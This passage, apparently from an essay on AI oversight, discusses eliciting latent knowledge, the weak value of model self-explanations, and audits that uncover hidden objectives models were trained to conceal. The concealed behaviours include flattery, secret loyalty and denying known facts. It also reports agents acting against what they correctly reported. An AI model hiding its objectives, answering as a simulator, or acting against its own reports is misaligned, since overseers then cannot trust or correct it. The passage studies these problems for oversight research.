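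Suppose the maker trains the night-time assistant to answer "Is the resident asleep?" using nights when the raters were certain of the answer. Later, a gas leak leaves her unconscious, and she looks asleep on the video. The translator would answer no, but the simulator would answer yes. Asking about something less specific to humans, such as how many options she will have in an hour, doesn't solve the problem, because people still have to supply the training answers, and the reporter could learn to predict what they would calculate from the video.

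Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem formally. They define an honest answer as the one that the system itself considers most probable. If $o$ is now what the *system* observes and $\Pr_A$ is its own probability, then the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest when, for every alternative $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o)$$

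They prove two results about training that rewards a system for its answers. If the evaluators make mistakes that the system can learn to predict, any system that always maximises this reward will be a simulator. If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a simulator, unless the training favours honest systems over equally capable dishonest ones.

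The second result shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show how often training would fail. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal activity. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so the difficulty arises even when human concepts fit perfectly. They say that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be when nothing in the system's model corresponds to the question.

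*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes one way to favour honest systems. Developers would train a model under evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. When using the model, they would ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This could work if the model extrapolates from better evaluators to the truth, but it might instead give answers that would satisfy a person who watches the video more carefully.

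*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from many of its responses, then checks how much of that belief's predictive value remains if the researchers use only a single probability that the model states when asked. For the best models, over 90% remained, but weaker models' stated probabilities were much poorer summaries. Since probability is one of the usual candidates for an agent-general concept, this gives some grounds for optimism about getting reports in such terms from current language models, at least on simple questions.

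Even an accurate report may not predict what a model will do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases from a simulated world of walls, keys and doors. In each, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but chose to move that way. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show that an overseer needs to check a model's actions as well as its answers.

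### Whether explanations improve predictions

Researchers can measure the value of an explanation by testing whether it helps someone predict what a model will do when the input changes. They call this *counterfactual simulatability*. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers questions with answers from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. For each question, the volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answer to an altered version. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" In a second phase, they also saw the model's explanation of its first answer.

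With the explanation, volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Explanations seemed to help when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the new question. At other times, volunteers abandoned a correct guess because of a plausible detail in the explanation. An overseer should therefore not treat her feeling of understanding as evidence that a description is accurate.

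Other language models benefited more from the same kinds of explanation. A weaker AI judge's accuracy improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. But an AI judge's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, so a description that helps an AI judge may not help a person.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of models' internal activity. An AI investigator first looked for odd behaviour in a model's answers and edited the prompt to find the causes. In one case, a Google model explaining code that generates random numbers misstated their range in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

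The researchers then gave other AI agents the original exchange and a proposed edit, and asked them to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that describe internal activity in words, including sparse autoencoders with labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly identified the feature as a cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change behaviour.

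This result counts against relying on labels alone, but not against steering and ablation. Karvonen and colleagues excluded those methods because an agent that could intervene could run something close to the real experiment. They also trained models to predict how edits would affect the models' own behaviour, and this skill carried over to new kinds of prompt. The predictors in these tests were all AI systems, so we still don't know how much the tools would help a person.

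### Finding an objective that a model hides

Another test is to give a model a hidden disposition and see whether an investigator can find it. Marks and colleagues did an early audit of this kind in 2025, on a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. In one technique, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, since a model that conceals something as an assistant may reveal it in another role.

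Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the approach in *AuditBench* to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. This tool used another AI to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text.

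Tools that read or alter internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only the model's output. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, where they trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to extract the fact was to write the first few words of an answer and let the model continue.

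These audits show that an investigator can often discover a value that a model doesn't disclose. But people devised the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' audit and the behaviours and secrets in the later studies, so each was described in human words before the audit began. Sheshadri and colleagues also needed such a description to decide whether a guess was right. None of this work tests whether an investigator could find a disposition that depends on a machine-specific concept, and success with flattery is weak evidence that an investigator could. The tools may also work less well on values that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues chose three tools that had succeeded in earlier audits, and found no benefit from them on behaviour that had arisen naturally.

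### The trade-off in numbers

An invented example makes the choice between descriptions more concrete. Suppose an overseer has two descriptions of the night-time assistant. The first uses human words and correctly predicts 95% of its decisions in familiar cases but only 40% in unfamiliar ones. The second uses agent-general terms and predicts 75% and 70%. If a share $u$ of all cases is unfamiliar, the descriptions are equally accurate when

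$$0.95(1-u) + 0.40u = 0.75(1-u) + 0.70u$$

The solution is $u = 0.4$, so the two descriptions are equally accurate when 40% of cases are unfamiliar. The last column below shows what her accuracy would be if she used the human description in familiar cases and the agent-general one in unfamiliar cases.

| Unfamiliar cases | Human words | Agent-general terms | Better description for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
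| 5% | 92% | 75% | 94% |
| 40% | 73% | 73% | 85% |
| 60% | 62% | 72% | 80% |

An accuracy of 40% would be worse than tossing a coin if the assistant had only two choices. Accuracy can fall below chance if a description is misleading as well as incomplete. In Hong and Roth's experiment, volunteers without explanations correctly predicted only 36% of the model's answers to questions that changed an underlying assumption. The 70% for the agent-general description may be too high, because the utilities that researchers fitted to language models changed when the task changed.

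On these figures, human words are the better choice for most household assistants, since it would be unusual for 40% of nights to be unfamiliar. But mistakes in unfamiliar cases may be more serious. Suppose each one costs ten times as much as a mistake in a familiar case. The descriptions then have the same expected cost when

$$0.20(1-u) = 10 \times 0.30u$$

which gives $u = 0.0625$. The overseer should switch to the agent-general description if more than about 6% of cases are unfamiliar.

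Using both descriptions looks better still, but she has to recognise which cases are unfamiliar. If 40% are unfamiliar and she tosses a coin to decide which description to use, her accuracy is 73%, the same as with either description alone. If she recognises 80% of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar ones, her accuracy rises to about 81%. This assumes that the cases she recognises are no easier to predict than the rest. The gas leak would be among the hardest unfamiliar cases to recognise, because an unconscious resident looks much like a sleeping one.

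### Human, agent-general and combined descriptions

A combined description of the assistant might read: "It tries to be considerate about the resident's sleep. It wakes her if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that a message is urgent. At night, it never acts or stays silent if doing so could permanently remove many of her options. Engineers have tested this on messages from known senders, but not on alarms." The second sentence combines a probability with the human word "urgent", and the third mostly uses concepts that apply to any agent.

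The table compares the three kinds of description. Its entries are judgements, because none of the experiments above compared all three.

| Use | Human words only | Agent-general terms only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Good in familiar cases, but may fail badly in new ones | Less precise, but possibly steadier | Better than either if the overseer recognises new cases |
| Checking | Easy to discuss, but can make a bad value look like a good one | Gives measurable limits, but misses harms that leave options open | Reveals cases in which the two parts disagree |
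| Correcting | Works well with written principles and examples | Works well with penalties and numerical thresholds | Allows both, but the corrections may conflict |
| Justifying | Gives reasons that people can accept or dispute | Seldom gives a reason by itself | Gives a reason and some evidence for it |

Combining the descriptions helps overseers most when they check the assistant's behavior. Suppose engineers simulate a gas leak and the assistant stays silent. An overseer who knows only that the assistant is considerate might excuse the silence as concern for the resident's sleep. The third sentence's limit on lost options rules out this excuse, because silence could leave her without any options. But an overseer who checked only that limit would miss an assistant that reads her private messages aloud to guests, which anyone can see is inconsiderate.

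The combination also lets the overseer describe people in human terms, as Armstrong wanted, and the AI in broader terms, as Worley wanted. If people can learn a word such as "velm" and predict better with it, she could add it too.

A longer description has drawbacks. The overseer may read the first sentence, think she understands the assistant and ignore the rest. The confidence of the volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment suggests this is a real danger. The parts of the description may also require different corrections. Training the assistant to protect options may make it wake the resident too often, while training it on examples of considerate behaviour may make it too quiet. Someone then has to decide which matters more, and will probably rely on human concepts to do so.

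The agent-general part is least useful for justification. Suppose the assistant holds back the hospital's message, and the resident is told that it estimated a 0.4% chance that the call was urgent. The resident can check that estimate, but it doesn't justify the 1% threshold. To defend the threshold, the maker would have to explain how much lost sleep is reasonable to accept for a chance to reach a sick father in time.
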